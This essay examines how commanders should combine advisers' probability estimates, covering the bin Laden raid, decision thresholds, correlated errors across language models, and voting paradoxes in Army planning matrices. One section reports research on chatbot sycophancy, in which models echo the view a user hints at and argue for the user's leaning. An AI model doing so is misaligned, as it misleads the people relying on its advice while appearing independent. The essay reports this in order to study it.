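In the spring of 2011 Obama had to decide whether to order a raid on a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, on evidence that bin Laden might be living there. Friedman and Zeckhauser draw on the journalist Mark Bowden's account of a key meeting. The leader of the CIA team hunting bin Laden put the chance that he was there at 95 per cent. Most people seemed to put it at about 80, Michael Morell of the CIA said 60, and some went as low as 40 or 30.

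Representative views of 95, 80, 60 and 40 per cent correspond to odds of 19, 4, 1.5 and 0.67. Averaging the log-odds is equivalent to taking the fourth root of the product of these odds. The product is 76, so the combined odds are 2.95.

| Method | Probability | Evidence for which it is suitable |
|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities | 69% | Shared by all |
| Average the log-odds | 75% | Shared by all |
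| Average the log-odds and double the result | 90% | Partly shared |
| Add the log-odds, from an even prior | 99% | Entirely separate |

The figure of 99 per cent is much too high, because adding the four log-odds would count the same intelligence four times. Morell reportedly said that the advisers differed because of their past experience: "We are all looking at the same things." He had worked on the mistaken assessments of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction and was wary of drawing strong conclusions from partial evidence. A lower prior would make the result even more extreme, because the formula would then treat the sceptics' 40 per cent as strong evidence that bin Laden was there.

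If everyone had the same evidence, a figure of about 70 to 75 per cent is reasonable. But that figure treats the four views as equally credible, and they probably weren't. Friedman and Zeckhauser would give less weight to the lowest estimate, because it came from a "Red Team" told to interpret the evidence sceptically. Without that estimate, the average rises to 78 per cent. The team leader knew the intelligence best but may have become attached to the theory. If most people in the room really estimated about 80 per cent, averaging everyone's estimates would give a figure closer to 80 than averaging four representative views.

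Bin Laden was there, and American forces killed him in the raid on 2 May 2011. This doesn't show that 99 per cent was the best estimate. An event with a 70 per cent chance also happens more often than not, so one outcome can't show which method is better.

### Does a range imply one number?

Obama complained that he was getting "probabilities that disguised uncertainty" from the figures instead of useful information, and he told the meeting that the chances were 50–50. Friedman and Zeckhauser reply that a range of probabilities always implies a single number.

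Their argument uses two urns. In one, 40 per cent of the marbles are red, and in the other 80 per cent are. You win a prize for drawing a red marble, but you can't tell the urns apart. Your chance of winning is 60 per cent, because you are equally likely to choose either urn. Acting as though it were lower would imply that you were more likely to choose the worse urn, which you have no reason to believe. If you thought the 80 per cent estimate twice as credible as the 40 per cent one, the answer would be 67 per cent. Likewise, a president who hears "between 40 and 80 per cent" and has no reason to favour any part of the range should decide as if the answer were 60.

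They apply this to vague words too. If "remote" means anything from 0 to 10 per cent, with no part of the range more likely than another, it amounts to an estimate of 5 per cent. When analysts actually put a danger at one in a million, 5 per cent is 50,000 times their estimate.

A single number does leave out how likely it is to change. Friedman and Zeckhauser therefore want analysts to give a separate measure, which they call responsiveness: how far new information could move the estimate within a stated time. They imagine three reports to Obama, all of which put the probability at 70 per cent today:

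- Analysts have exhausted their sources. In a month, their estimate is equally likely to be 60, 70 or 80 per cent.
- Some information is on its way. There is a 75 per cent chance that the estimate will rise to 80, a 20 per cent chance that it will fall to 50, and a 5 per cent chance that analysts will learn that bin Laden is not there.
- Decisive information may arrive. There is a 35 per cent chance of confirming that he is there, a 15 per cent chance of ruling it out, and a 50 per cent chance that the estimate will stay at 70.

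In each report, the possible future estimates average 70 per cent. They have to, because analysts who expected their estimate to rise should have raised it already. Staff can use this to check whether their own forecasts make sense.

The economist John Kay's *The Point Of Probabilities* sides with Obama and disputes Friedman and Zeckhauser's reading of "50–50" as an estimate that was too low. On this view, Obama meant that he had to decide without knowing whether bin Laden was there, and the percentages hid this. Obama's words are consistent with both readings.

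Friedman and Zeckhauser are right that whoever orders a raid is acting as though the probability is high enough to justify it, even if that person refuses to name a figure. But the objection is stronger against their proposal that analysts settle on one combined estimate before they brief the president. A president who heard only "70 per cent" would not know that the figure depended on how much the analysts trusted the Red Team, or that every estimate came from the same intelligence. The president needs the combined number, the individual estimates and an account of the evidence those estimates share.

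A commander can also keep the range of estimates instead of reducing it to one number. The Cambridge survey *Opinion Pooling* includes imprecise probabilities, which represent a group's view by a set of probabilities, among the main ways of combining opinions. This avoids false precision, but whether the commander can decide from a range depends on how high the probability has to be before acting is worthwhile.

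### The probability at which to act

A commander can make two kinds of error: acting when the claim is false, and holding back when it is true. Let F be the cost of acting wrongly and M the cost of missing a real opportunity or threat. If the probability that the claim is true is p, acting has an expected cost of (1−p) × F, and holding back has an expected cost of p × M. Acting is better when p × M is greater than (1−p) × F, which means when:

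p > F / (F + M)

If hitting a column of refugees is as bad as letting a military convoy pass, the threshold is 50 per cent. If it is three times as bad, the threshold is 75 per cent, and if it is nine times as bad, 90 per cent. The commander is not entirely free to decide how much worse one error is than the other, because the laws of war protect civilians, but the formula gives the threshold that follows from a given judgment.

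Given the disagreement between the machine and the two officers, the probability that the convoy is military is 42 per cent if the machine is right 80 per cent of the time and 62 per cent if it is right 90 per cent of the time. If the threshold for firing is 50 per cent, the decision depends on which accuracy figure is correct. With a threshold of 75 per cent, the commander should hold fire in both cases.

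The same test shows when disagreement among Obama's advisers mattered. If he thought missing bin Laden would be twice as bad as raiding the wrong house, his threshold was 33 per cent, and all four representative estimates supported the raid. If he thought raiding the wrong house would be three times as bad as missing bin Laden, his threshold was 75 per cent, and the choice of formula could have changed his decision.

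The threshold can also be used to work out the value of waiting. Suppose it is 90 per cent. In the first two of Friedman and Zeckhauser's imagined reports, no new information could raise the estimate that far, so waiting could not change the decision. In the third, there is a 35 per cent chance of confirmation, which would let the president act without risk of a mistake. Waiting therefore halves the expected cost, from 0.7 × M to 0.35 × M. The president would have to weigh this gain against the risk that bin Laden would notice the surveillance and leave.

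Analysts should not build caution into their probability estimates. Friedman and Zeckhauser note that people tend to lower their estimates when they fear disappointment and raise them when they fear an attack. If an analyst lowers 80 per cent to 70 out of caution, and the commander then applies a threshold of 75 per cent that already allows for the harm a mistake would do, the same caution counts twice and prevents a justified action.

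### When war differs from the test

All of this assumes that the commander knows how accurate each adviser is. *Towards Group Learning* (2022) points out that log-odds weights are optimal only when they are calculated from the advisers' true accuracies, which are unknown in practice. In its model, people judge an expert's competence by how often they expect to agree with that expert. Commanders who seldom learn the right answer may judge advisers in a similar way, and would then give the most weight to those who share their mistakes.

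Tests give a better figure, but a small test can mislead. If an adviser was right in five cases out of five, the estimated accuracy is 100 per cent and the weight is infinite. Berend and Kontorovich discuss several remedies, including a Bayesian method. A simple version treats every accuracy as equally likely before the test, so an adviser who was right k times out of m has an expected accuracy of (k+1)/(m+2). Five out of five then gives 86 per cent. A machine that was right in 16 cases out of 20 gets 77 per cent instead of 80, which lowers the chance that the disputed convoy is military from 42 to 38 per cent. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) also describes the optimal weights as problematic in real life and studies weights with upper and lower limits, which would stop one adviser from dominating.

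If advisers state probabilities, the staff should check their calibration against cases whose outcome is known. A common measure of overall quality is the Brier score, the average of (p − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the claim was true and 0 if it was false, so lower scores are better. An adviser who always says 80 per cent and is right 80 per cent of the time scores 0.16, while one who is right just as often but always says 95 per cent scores 0.18. The staff can correct this overconfidence by setting a below 1 in the extremizing formula; in this example, a = 0.47 turns 95 per cent into 80 per cent.

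Intelligence services have rarely been able to do this. Friedman and Zeckhauser wrote in 2013 that analysts tended not to state their estimates in a form that anyone could score, and that leaders were tempted to judge advisers by a few cases.

Even a good test record may not apply in war. Suppose the machine is right 95 per cent of the time in clear weather and 50 per cent under cloud, and it again says the convoy is military while two officers say it is civilian. On a clear day, the probability that the convoy is military is 78 per cent. Under cloud, the machine's answer adds no information, and the probability is 16 per cent. Using the machine's average accuracy gives 42 per cent, which is far too low for clear weather and far too high for cloud.

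A single accuracy figure can also hide a tendency to err in one direction. Suppose the machine labels 95 per cent of military convoys correctly but only 65 per cent of civilian ones. It still scores 80 per cent in a test with equal numbers of each. But its military label multiplies the odds by only 2.7 (95/35), not 4, so the disputed convoy has a 33 per cent chance of being military. A staff should therefore ask for both error rates.

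The prior can change as well. If only one convoy in ten on this road is military, instead of one in two, the 42 per cent falls to about 8 per cent. The Patriot crews in Iraq had the same problem, because friendly aircraft greatly outnumbered enemy missiles. In war, the enemy can change the prior overnight by moving its supplies to another road or putting them in civilian trucks, so the prior may be harder to estimate from data than Berend and Kontorovich suggest.

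A commander who cannot get a reliable accuracy figure can repeat the calculation with the lowest and highest plausible figures. If the machine's accuracy in this area could be anything from 60 to 90 per cent, the probability that the disputed convoy is military lies between 22 and 62 per cent. If the threshold for firing is 75 per cent, the commander should hold fire whatever the machine's true accuracy is. If the threshold is 50 per cent, the decision depends on that unknown accuracy, and observing the trucks again would help more than improving the formula.

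## When do several agreeing advisers count as only one?

Suppose the commander facing the disputed convoy brings in a second machine, which is also right 80 per cent of the time. Like the first machine, it classifies the trucks as military, while the two officers still judge them to be civilian. If the two machines' errors are unrelated, the second answer multiplies the odds by 4 again, and the probability that the convoy is military rises from 42 to 75 per cent. But if the second machine runs a copy of the same software on the same video, it would give the same answer whether or not that answer was right, so the probability stays at 42 per cent. A commander who attacks whenever the probability is above 50 per cent would therefore attack in the first case and hold fire in the second, even though the four opinions are the same in both.

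Agreement is evidence only so far as one adviser could have been right when the other was wrong. Most pairs of advisers lie somewhere between independence and copying. If two advisers are each right with probability p, and r is the correlation between their errors (0 if the errors are unrelated, 1 if the two always err together), their agreement multiplies the odds by:

(p² + r × p(1−p)) / ((1−p)² + r × p(1−p))

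| Correlation of the machines' errors | Factor for the odds | Probability that the convoy is military |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 75% |
| 0.25 | 8.5 | 61% |
| 0.5 | 6 | 52% |
| 0.75 | 4.75 | 47% |
| 1 | 4 | 42% |

Even a moderate correlation between two machines removes most of the value of the second one's opinion. At a correlation of 0.5, the second machine adds 10 percentage points, compared with 33 if the two were uncorrelated.

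If both officers relied on one informant's report, their agreement also counts only once, and a single machine against the pair gives 63 per cent instead of 42. A commander who discounts the machines' agreement but not the officers' will favour the officers for no good reason.

### The effective number of advisers

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a group of advisers with related errors provides as much information as a smaller group of independent ones. If n advisers give equally good estimates, and every pair of them has an error correlation of r, then:

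effective number = n / (1 + (n−1) × r)

If each estimate has an error variance of v, the average of m independent estimates has a variance of v/m. If the errors of any two advisers have a correlation of r, the average of n estimates has a variance of v × (1 + (n−1) × r) / n. Setting the two variances equal and solving for m gives the formula for the effective number of advisers. As n grows, that number approaches 1/r but never passes it, because averaging cancels only the part of the error that differs between advisers.

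| Correlation | 3 advisers | 5 advisers | 10 advisers | Any number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 5.3 | at most 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.7 | at most 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | at most 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | at most 1.25 |

Suppose ten officers each estimate the number of tanks behind a ridge, and each is typically off by 10. If their errors are unrelated, the average of their estimates is typically off by about 3. If the correlation between any two officers' errors is 0.5, the average is typically off by about 7, and adding a hundred more such officers would hardly improve it. The average of just two officers with unrelated errors would be slightly more accurate than the average of these ten.

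The formula assumes that all advisers are equally accurate and that the errors of every pair are equally correlated, and it is only a rough guide for yes-or-no answers. A staff can estimate the correlation from past cases with known outcomes. Suppose two machines each made 20 mistakes in the same 100 cases. If their errors were unrelated, both would be expected to be wrong in about 4 of those cases. If both were wrong in 12, the correlation between their errors is 0.5.

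### How advisers come to share errors

When agreeing advisers count as only one, it is often because they all relied on the same information. Officers who watch the same video feed all miss what it doesn't show, and staff sections that consult the same outdated database all repeat its mistakes, as reportedly happened before the Minab strike. Using different software does not remove this problem. *TriShieldRAG* (2026), a civilian computer-security study, polled models from three vendors in the United States and France and found that their errors were not independent when all three read the same supplied text, even though they had been trained differently.

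Advisers can also share an underlying model. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, gave 15 small open models hundreds of questions whose answers people can only estimate. For a typical model, about 91 per cent of the variation in error came from the question and 9 per cent from differences between attempts. Thirty answers from the same model were therefore worth about 1.1 independent estimates. Averaging them reduced the error by 1.7 per cent, whereas averaging answers that scattered evenly around the truth would have reduced it by at least 74 per cent.

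Three rounds of debate among the copies removed 93 per cent of the disagreement within a team but left the error they shared almost unchanged. A staff officer who asks the same model five times, or has five copies debate until they agree, gets a more uniform answer that is hardly more accurate.

The overlap is harder to see when an officer drafts an estimate with a model and submits it as their own. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) had 416 civilian raters judge 3,957 items, such as factual claims and possibly unsafe actions by AI agents. On questions that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet got wrong, groups of three unaided raters were right 36.7 per cent of the time, while groups that saw three candidate answers from the model were right 20.6 per cent of the time. Overall accuracy was about 62 per cent with or without the model's answers, because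 the assisted groups did better where the model was right, but they were much less useful as a check on the model. Shi and colleagues caution that they compared conditions without establishing that the assistance caused the difference.

Using AI does not always make people's errors more alike. In a cancer-diagnosis experiment, *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), some participants had AI help on the first 15 cases and none on the next 15. On the later cases, their score for errors in common was 18, compared with 32 in the control group. Officers might therefore train with a model and still give independent advice later, as long as they stop using it before forming their estimates.

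Advisers may also agree because they copy each other. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that early opinions can set off a cascade, in which later speakers follow earlier ones and the group settles on a wrong answer. Suppose ten officers, each right 70 per cent of the time, speak in turn. If the first two reach the same conclusion independently and the other eight follow them, the commander hears ten matching opinions but has evidence from only two, and the shared conclusion is right about 84 per cent of the time. If all ten had reached it independently, it would be right more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

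### Advice that follows the commander's lead

A language model can also pick up the commander's own opinion from the wording of a question and return it as advice, which researchers call sycophancy. Suppose a machine is right 80 per cent of the time on a neutral question, but in 30 per cent of cases it repeats the view the commander has hinted at. Its agreement then multiplies the odds that the commander is right by about 2, instead of by 4 as it would without sycophancy. Its disagreement still divides them by 4, because an answer that contradicts the commander cannot be sycophantic. If the commander gives three models the same hint, all three may repeat it.

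A flattering chatbot does less damage than one might expect, at least to civilians making everyday economic choices. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,500 participants said which way they were leaning on problems such as investing money or forecasting share prices. Some discussed the problem with a chatbot before deciding. The chatbot gave 63 per cent more arguments for the participant's leaning than against it. Yet people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together if they had chatted than if they had not. Of 249 researchers surveyed for the paper, 82 per cent had predicted that the chats would move participants further apart.

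This is probably because users learned something from the advice and corrected for the flattery they were used to. When the experimenters made the chatbot more flattering than usual, choices converged less, though they still did not move apart. Choices also converged less among people who seldom used AI, so officers who are new to these tools may be the easiest to mislead.

Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* quotes a Princeton study in which a popular chatbot's default replies made people more confident but brought them no closer to the truth. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, confidence also rose, but so did accuracy on questions with a correct answer. Commanders can't tell from feeling more confident whether they have also become more accurate. The obvious precaution is to ask the machine for its estimate before revealing a preference, which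 is also good practice with a staff of officers.

### Deception through a shared input

If the officers and the machines all depend on the same overhead camera, an enemy who parks dummy tanks in a field can lead them all to the same wrong conclusion.

*Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) tested whether AI models and people could spot fake evidence for civil lawsuits. Four models and 136 members of the public looked at real photographs of things like damaged cars, along with AI-generated imitations. The models' errors were strongly correlated with each other and largely unrelated to people's. None of the models mistook a real photograph for a fake, but on average they caught only 5.9 per cent of the fakes from the image generator whose work was hardest to detect.

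Even if the models' errors had been unrelated, this problem would have remained. If four models each independently catch 6 per cent of fakes, all four will still miss a given fake about 78 per cent of the time. People did no better than guessing on the fakes from the two strongest generators. Independent advisers protect a commander only if at least one of them has some ability to detect the deception. When the picture is false, a patrol or an intercepted radio message may help the commander more than another look at it.

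Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, argue that widespread use of similar models, or model monoculture, weakens an armed force's ability to recognise novelty, deception and surprise. They base this on the theory of command and did not test it, but there is a statistical reason to take it seriously. Ordinary tests measure how often models fail together on cases that were not chosen to make them fail. An enemy with access to the same commercial models can search for cases where all of them fail, so the correlation between their failures could be much higher in war than ordinary tests suggest.

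### How alike are different models' mistakes?

All the measurements so far come from civilian tasks. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, while random choices would have matched a third of the time. In another set of 349 models, the rate was 42 per cent, against 13 per cent for random choices. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

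Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula for the effective number to nine models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges, and adding more similar models could not raise that figure above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. Their unanimous answers were wrong 9 per cent of the time.

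*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events. Spiro contrasts this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, taken from earlier research. This comparison probably overstates the difference. Spiro measured each error as the difference between the forecast and what happened, so when something unlikely occurs, every sensible forecaster has a large error in the same direction. That raises the correlation even if the forecasters' reasoning has nothing in common.

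Shi and colleagues made a fairer comparison by testing people and models on the same questions. The errors of Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini had a correlation of 0.60, while those of a human group and a model had a correlation of 0.41. Fortuna and Bertalanič found a correlation of 0.59 between different small models. The results can also depend on the grading method. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) compared models from six companies on 41 questions and got 0.43 with one method and 0.21 with another.

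| Pair of advisers | Error correlation | Independent advisers the pair is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Two runs of one small model (Fortuna and Bertalanič) | 0.91 | 1.05 |
| Two companies' models, forecasting (Spiro) | 0.77 | 1.13 |
| Two companies' models, judging text and AI behaviour (Shi and colleagues) | 0.60 | 1.25 |
| Two different small models, estimating quantities (Fortuna and Bertalanič) | 0.59 | 1.26 |
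| A human group and a model (Shi and colleagues) | 0.41 | 1.42 |
| Two of nine models, comparing sentences (Kohli) | 0.39 | 1.44 |

Only rows from the same study are safe to compare, because studies differ in their tasks and in how they measure errors. In Shi and colleagues' study, the majority view of three people was a better second opinion on a model than another company's model was.

People's judgments are correlated too. Kohli estimated that ten human annotators were worth between four and six independent ones, about twice the figure for the nine models. This overstates the humans' independence, because the "correct" answer was whatever most of 100 annotators had chosen, so a mistake that most people shared did not count as a mistake. Berger and colleagues cite research showing that people's decisions correlate more with other people's than with machines'. A commander may therefore gain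 more from adding a machine to a group of four officers, or an officer to a group of four machines, than from adding another adviser of the same kind.

### Counting the same evidence twice

People often treat repeated evidence as new evidence, which economists call correlation neglect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by Enke and Zimmermann (2017) that demonstrated it. A commander could easily make this mistake with a machine. Suppose a commander watches drone video and concludes there is a 70 per cent chance that a convoy is military, and a machine that has analysed the same video also reports 70 per cent. Treating the two as separate evidence gives 84 per cent, so a commander with a threshold of 75 per cent would fire, even though the machine's report added no evidence beyond the video.

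Amin and colleagues model what happens when a person who makes this mistake receives advice from an AI. If the two share little evidence, the advice helps anyway. If they share a moderate amount, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse, and only a sufficiently capable one improves them. If they share a lot, either the person or the AI would do better alone than the person does with the AI's advice. This is a mathematical result, but Amin and colleagues also cite a study of radiologists in which AI predictions worsened some diagnoses because the doctors combined them badly with what they already knew.

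Software can encourage the error by presenting conclusions from its own parts as if they came from separate advisers. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice from an AI that combined photographs with technical specifications. Some participants also saw what the AI had concluded from each source. The researchers chose the cars so that the AI was right 75 per cent of the time whether or not the two conclusions matched. Participants followed the advice more often when they saw the conclusions match, even when the advice was wrong, but seeing them conflict made no difference.

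The participants gave weight to the match between two sources without knowing whether it deserved any, although in most real systems such a match would be worth something. A targeting display that shows matching labels from radar and video could lead an officer to do the same, particularly if one label influenced the other.

Too little disagreement can be a warning that advisers are not independent. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate that among 20 independent advisers who are each right 90 per cent of the time, at least two dissent in about 61 per cent of cases, even though the majority is almost always right. By the same reasoning, five independent advisers who are each right 80 per cent of the time should be unanimous in only a third of cases. If a staff's five advisers all agree nine times out of ten,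 either most of the questions are easy or the advisers share their errors. A commander who treats every split as a malfunction might replace a panel that works well with one that always agrees.

### Would several vendors' models help?

If the different companies' models on GenAI.mil made different mistakes, asking several of them would be an easy way to get independent advice. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (2026) estimates the value of such independence with a simulation in which 60 people judged a claim with help from an AI that was right 85 per cent of the time. The group was right 85 per cent of the time when everyone saw the same AI prediction, and 99 per cent of the time when each person saw a separate, independent one.

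Real developers' models are much less independent than that. In Kohli's panel, pairs of models from the same developer had an error correlation of about 0.44, against 0.39 for pairs from different developers. Keeping only the best model from each of the seven developers lowered the effective number from 2.2 to 1.9. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) found that models with a common origin were no more likely to share wrong answers than unrelated ones. Kim and colleagues found that two mistaken models gave the same answer more often when they shared a developer, but only by 2 to 7 percentage points. Developers train on much of the same public text, which may explain why switching between them matters so little.

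Combining answers from different models still works better than repeating one model. Among the small models that Fortuna and Bertalanič tested, thirty answers from different models were equivalent to 1.65 independent estimates, compared with 1.1 for thirty answers from the same model. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which voting among three AI-written versions of a program cut average failures from about 387 to 131. In another study it cites, combining models improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent.

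The main drawback of combining models is that weaker ones can make the combined answer worse than the best model's. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84 per cent of legal questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. The same can happen with numerical estimates. Suppose one machine's vehicle counts are typically off by 10 and another company's by 15. If their errors are unrelated, a simple average is off by about 9, which is better than either machine. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, the average is off by about 11, and the commander would do better to ignore the second machine. But the commander can only do that if they know which machine is better. Without a reliable test, averaging at least avoids relying entirely on the worse one.

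Agreement among advisers can also give false reassurance. *ClinEdge* (2026) tested seven medical AI systems on difficult cases from real patients. On 9 of its 11 multiple-choice cases, most of the systems chose the same wrong option. Because the benchmark concentrates on cases that such systems get wrong, it exaggerates how often this happens in ordinary practice. But doctors and commanders are most likely to want a second opinion on hard cases.

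Armed forces have better reasons to use several vendors than the hope of independent advice. A second vendor can replace the first if it fails, withdraws or turns out to be compromised, and for this it doesn't matter much whether the two models make the same everyday mistakes. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research and engineering chief, said on a podcast in March 2026 that his main concern about Anthropic was that users might come to depend on a single untrustworthy tool, which a rogue developer could "poison". According to Washington Technology, the Pentagon then declared Anthropic's products a supply-chain risk and began replacing them while military planners were still using them.

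A force that wants independent advice should choose its models by their measured errors. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) tested combinations in which one model checked the work of others. A checker from a different model family shared no fewer errors than one from the same family. The combination whose errors least resembled those of the original judge improved accuracy by 10 percentage points, while the one whose errors resembled them most improved it by 3 points. With only six combinations, this result is only suggestive, but a staff could run the same comparison on its own past cases.

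A second adviser that uses different input may help more than one from a different vendor. Suppose the commander can get a second opinion on the convoy from another company's model, which is right 80 per cent of the time but uses the same video, or from a heat sensor, which is right only 70 per cent of the time. If the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.6, agreement from the second model raises the probability that the convoy is military from 42 to 50 per cent. Agreement from the less accurate heat sensor raises it from 42 to 63 per cent if the sensor's errors are unrelated to those of the first model and the officers.

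## What if the advisers disagree about what to do?

No sensor can measure whether a column of trucks is worth attacking, though a heat sensor can help a commander judge whether it is military. The formulas for combining estimates assume that there is a true answer, but there is often no true answer about what to do. Economists and philosophers have proved that any rule for merging recommendations breaks at least one condition that most people would think sensible. Their results apply to the table US Army staffs use to compare plans.

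### How facts and values mix

Suppose two officers both think that a dawn attack has a 60 per cent chance of success. One fears that the enemy will dig in during any delay, and would attack at any chance above 40 per cent. The other worries more about the casualties of a failed attack, and wants a chance of at least 80 per cent. The first therefore recommends the attack and the second advises against it. A commander who thinks they disagree about the enemy might spend hours sending out a patrol. The officers would still disagree unless the patrol's report moved their estimate to 40 per cent or lower, or to 80 per cent or higher.

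Matching recommendations can mislead too. If the bold officer puts the chance at 45 per cent and the cautious one at 95, both recommend attacking despite their very different views of the enemy. A commander who would attack only at 70 per cent or more needs to know which of them is right, but cannot tell from their recommendations that they disagree.

A recommendation to act shows only that the adviser's probability is above the adviser's own threshold for acting. When there are several plans, the recommendation also depends on how the adviser weighs casualties against time, fuel and anything else that differs between the plans. The commander can't separate the adviser's probabilities from the threshold and these trade-offs without asking.

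### The decision matrix is a vote

When a staff fills in the Army's decision matrix with ranks, it can multiply each rank by the criterion's weight before adding up:

total for a plan = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Here r is the plan's rank on a criterion and w is the weight of that criterion. The plan with the lowest total is chosen. This aggregation rule works like a weighted vote, in which w determines how much each criterion's ranking counts.

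Whoever sets the weights has a lot of influence. Brender's method for choosing between plans uses the two to four most serious risks as criteria. Risks to the mission must outweigh risks to the force, but Brender leaves the size of the weights "completely at the planner's discretion". Planners can also assign the weights backwards. Schropfer, an Army captain writing in *Army Chemical Review* in 2016, calls improper weighting a common mistake that makes the matrix give wrong results. Suppose plan A ranks first on the more important of two criteria and second on the other, plan B does the reverse, and the lowest total wins. If the more important criterion has a weight of 2 and the other a weight of 1, A scores 4 and B scores 5, so A wins. A planner who remembers that low numbers are good might put the 2 on the less important criterion instead, which reverses the scores and makes B win.

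Even with correct weights, a plan that is no adviser's first choice can change which plan wins. Suppose three advisers rank three plans in the order A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A. Each adviser's favourite gets 2 points, the next plan 1 and the last 0. B wins with 7 points to A's 6. If C were removed, A would win, because three of the five advisers prefer it to B.

| Plan | Points from the three advisers | Points from the two advisers | Total |
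|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Option B beats option A by 7 points to 6. All five advisers rank C below B, so nobody would choose C while B was available. But if the staff removes C from the list, A beats B by 3 to 2. The same reversal would happen if the five rankings came from equally weighted criteria instead of advisers.

This matters more when a machine draws up the list, because software can easily produce many versions of one plan. In the example, each extra plan that everyone ranks just below B gains B 2 points on A. With eight of these, B beats A by 42 to 27, though three of the five advisers still prefer A. This can happen even if the software doesn't favour B, as long as B is easier to vary than A. In the Air Force's DASH experiments, the tools offered several times as many options as people did. Human planners can have the same effect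 on a smaller scale when they add throwaway plans that resemble the one they were told to produce.

The Army's more refined scoring method, which gives the worst plan on each criterion 0 and the best 100, does not solve the problem. Suppose the commander counts casualties double, and plan C is worse than plan B in every way:

| Plan | Casualties | Hours needed | Score without C | Score with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
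| A | 40 | 30 | 200 | 200 |
| B | 90 | 24 | 100 | 280 |
| C | 540 | 27 | – | 50 |

Without plan C, plan B has the most casualties and gets 0 points for them. Adding C widens the scale so much that B's 90 casualties get 90 points before doubling, almost as many as A's 40 casualties get. The commander would then accept 50 more casualties to save six hours, only because someone added a much worse plan to the list.

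Staffs have some protection against this because *ATP 5-0.2-1*, the Army's 2020 staff guide, has them reject any plan that does not differ significantly from the others or is not worth its cost or risk. If they apply those tests strictly, they will remove the variants of B in the voting example and the 540-casualty plan in the scoring example. They can also remove any plan that another plan beats on every criterion. But a third plan with some real merit can still change the order of the first two. The complete remedy is to ask the commander directly whether saving six hours is worth 50 casualties, because the answer does not depend on which other plans are on the list.

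### Plans that beat each other in a circle

Comparing the plans in pairs avoids the problem of weak variants but creates another. Suppose a force can cross a river in the north (A), cross it in the south (B) or wait for reinforcements (C), and three advisers rank the plans as follows:

| Adviser | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations officer | A | B | C |
| Logistics officer | B | C | A |
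| Machine | C | A | B |

Suppose two of three advisers prefer plan A to plan B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Whichever plan the commander chooses, a majority prefers another, even though each adviser's ranking is consistent. If the staff compares A with B first and then puts the winner against C, C wins. If it starts with B and C, A wins, and if it starts with C and A, B wins. An officer who arranges the briefing, or a program that presents options two at a time, can therefore settle the outcome by choosing the order, without giving any advice.

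The American economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that there is no perfect way round such difficulties. Consider any rule that always turns several people's rankings of three or more plans into one consistent ranking, whatever those rankings are. Arrow's theorem is that no such rule can meet all of these conditions:

- If everyone ranks one plan above another, the combined ranking does so too.
- The combined order of any two plans depends only on how people rank those two.
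- No single person's ranking always decides the result.

Adding up ranks breaks the condition about pairs, which is why the placement of plan C could determine whether A or B ranked higher. Majority votes on pairs of plans don't always produce a consistent ranking. A headquarters that always adopts the operations officer's ranking gets a consistent order, but the other advisers' rankings have no effect.

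Despite Arrow's theorem, cycles may never appear if all the advisers broadly agree, or if the plans differ in only one respect, such as how far to advance. The theorem also applies only to rankings, so a rule based on amounts, such as how many casualties an hour is worth, uses more information and can avoid the theorem's result.

### When each condition passes and the strike does not

Disagreement can also produce a contradiction when a decision has several parts. Suppose a strike on an ammunition store requires both a lawful target and an acceptable level of civilian harm (the actual law is more detailed). Three advisers give these answers:

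| Adviser | Lawful target? | Acceptable harm? | Strike? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence officer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fires officer | Yes | No | No |
| Machine | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Two of the three advisers accept each condition for a strike, but only one accepts both. If the commander asks about the conditions separately, a majority accepts each one, which supports a strike. But a majority opposes the strike if the commander asks for recommendations instead, even though none of the advisers has made a mistake in logic.

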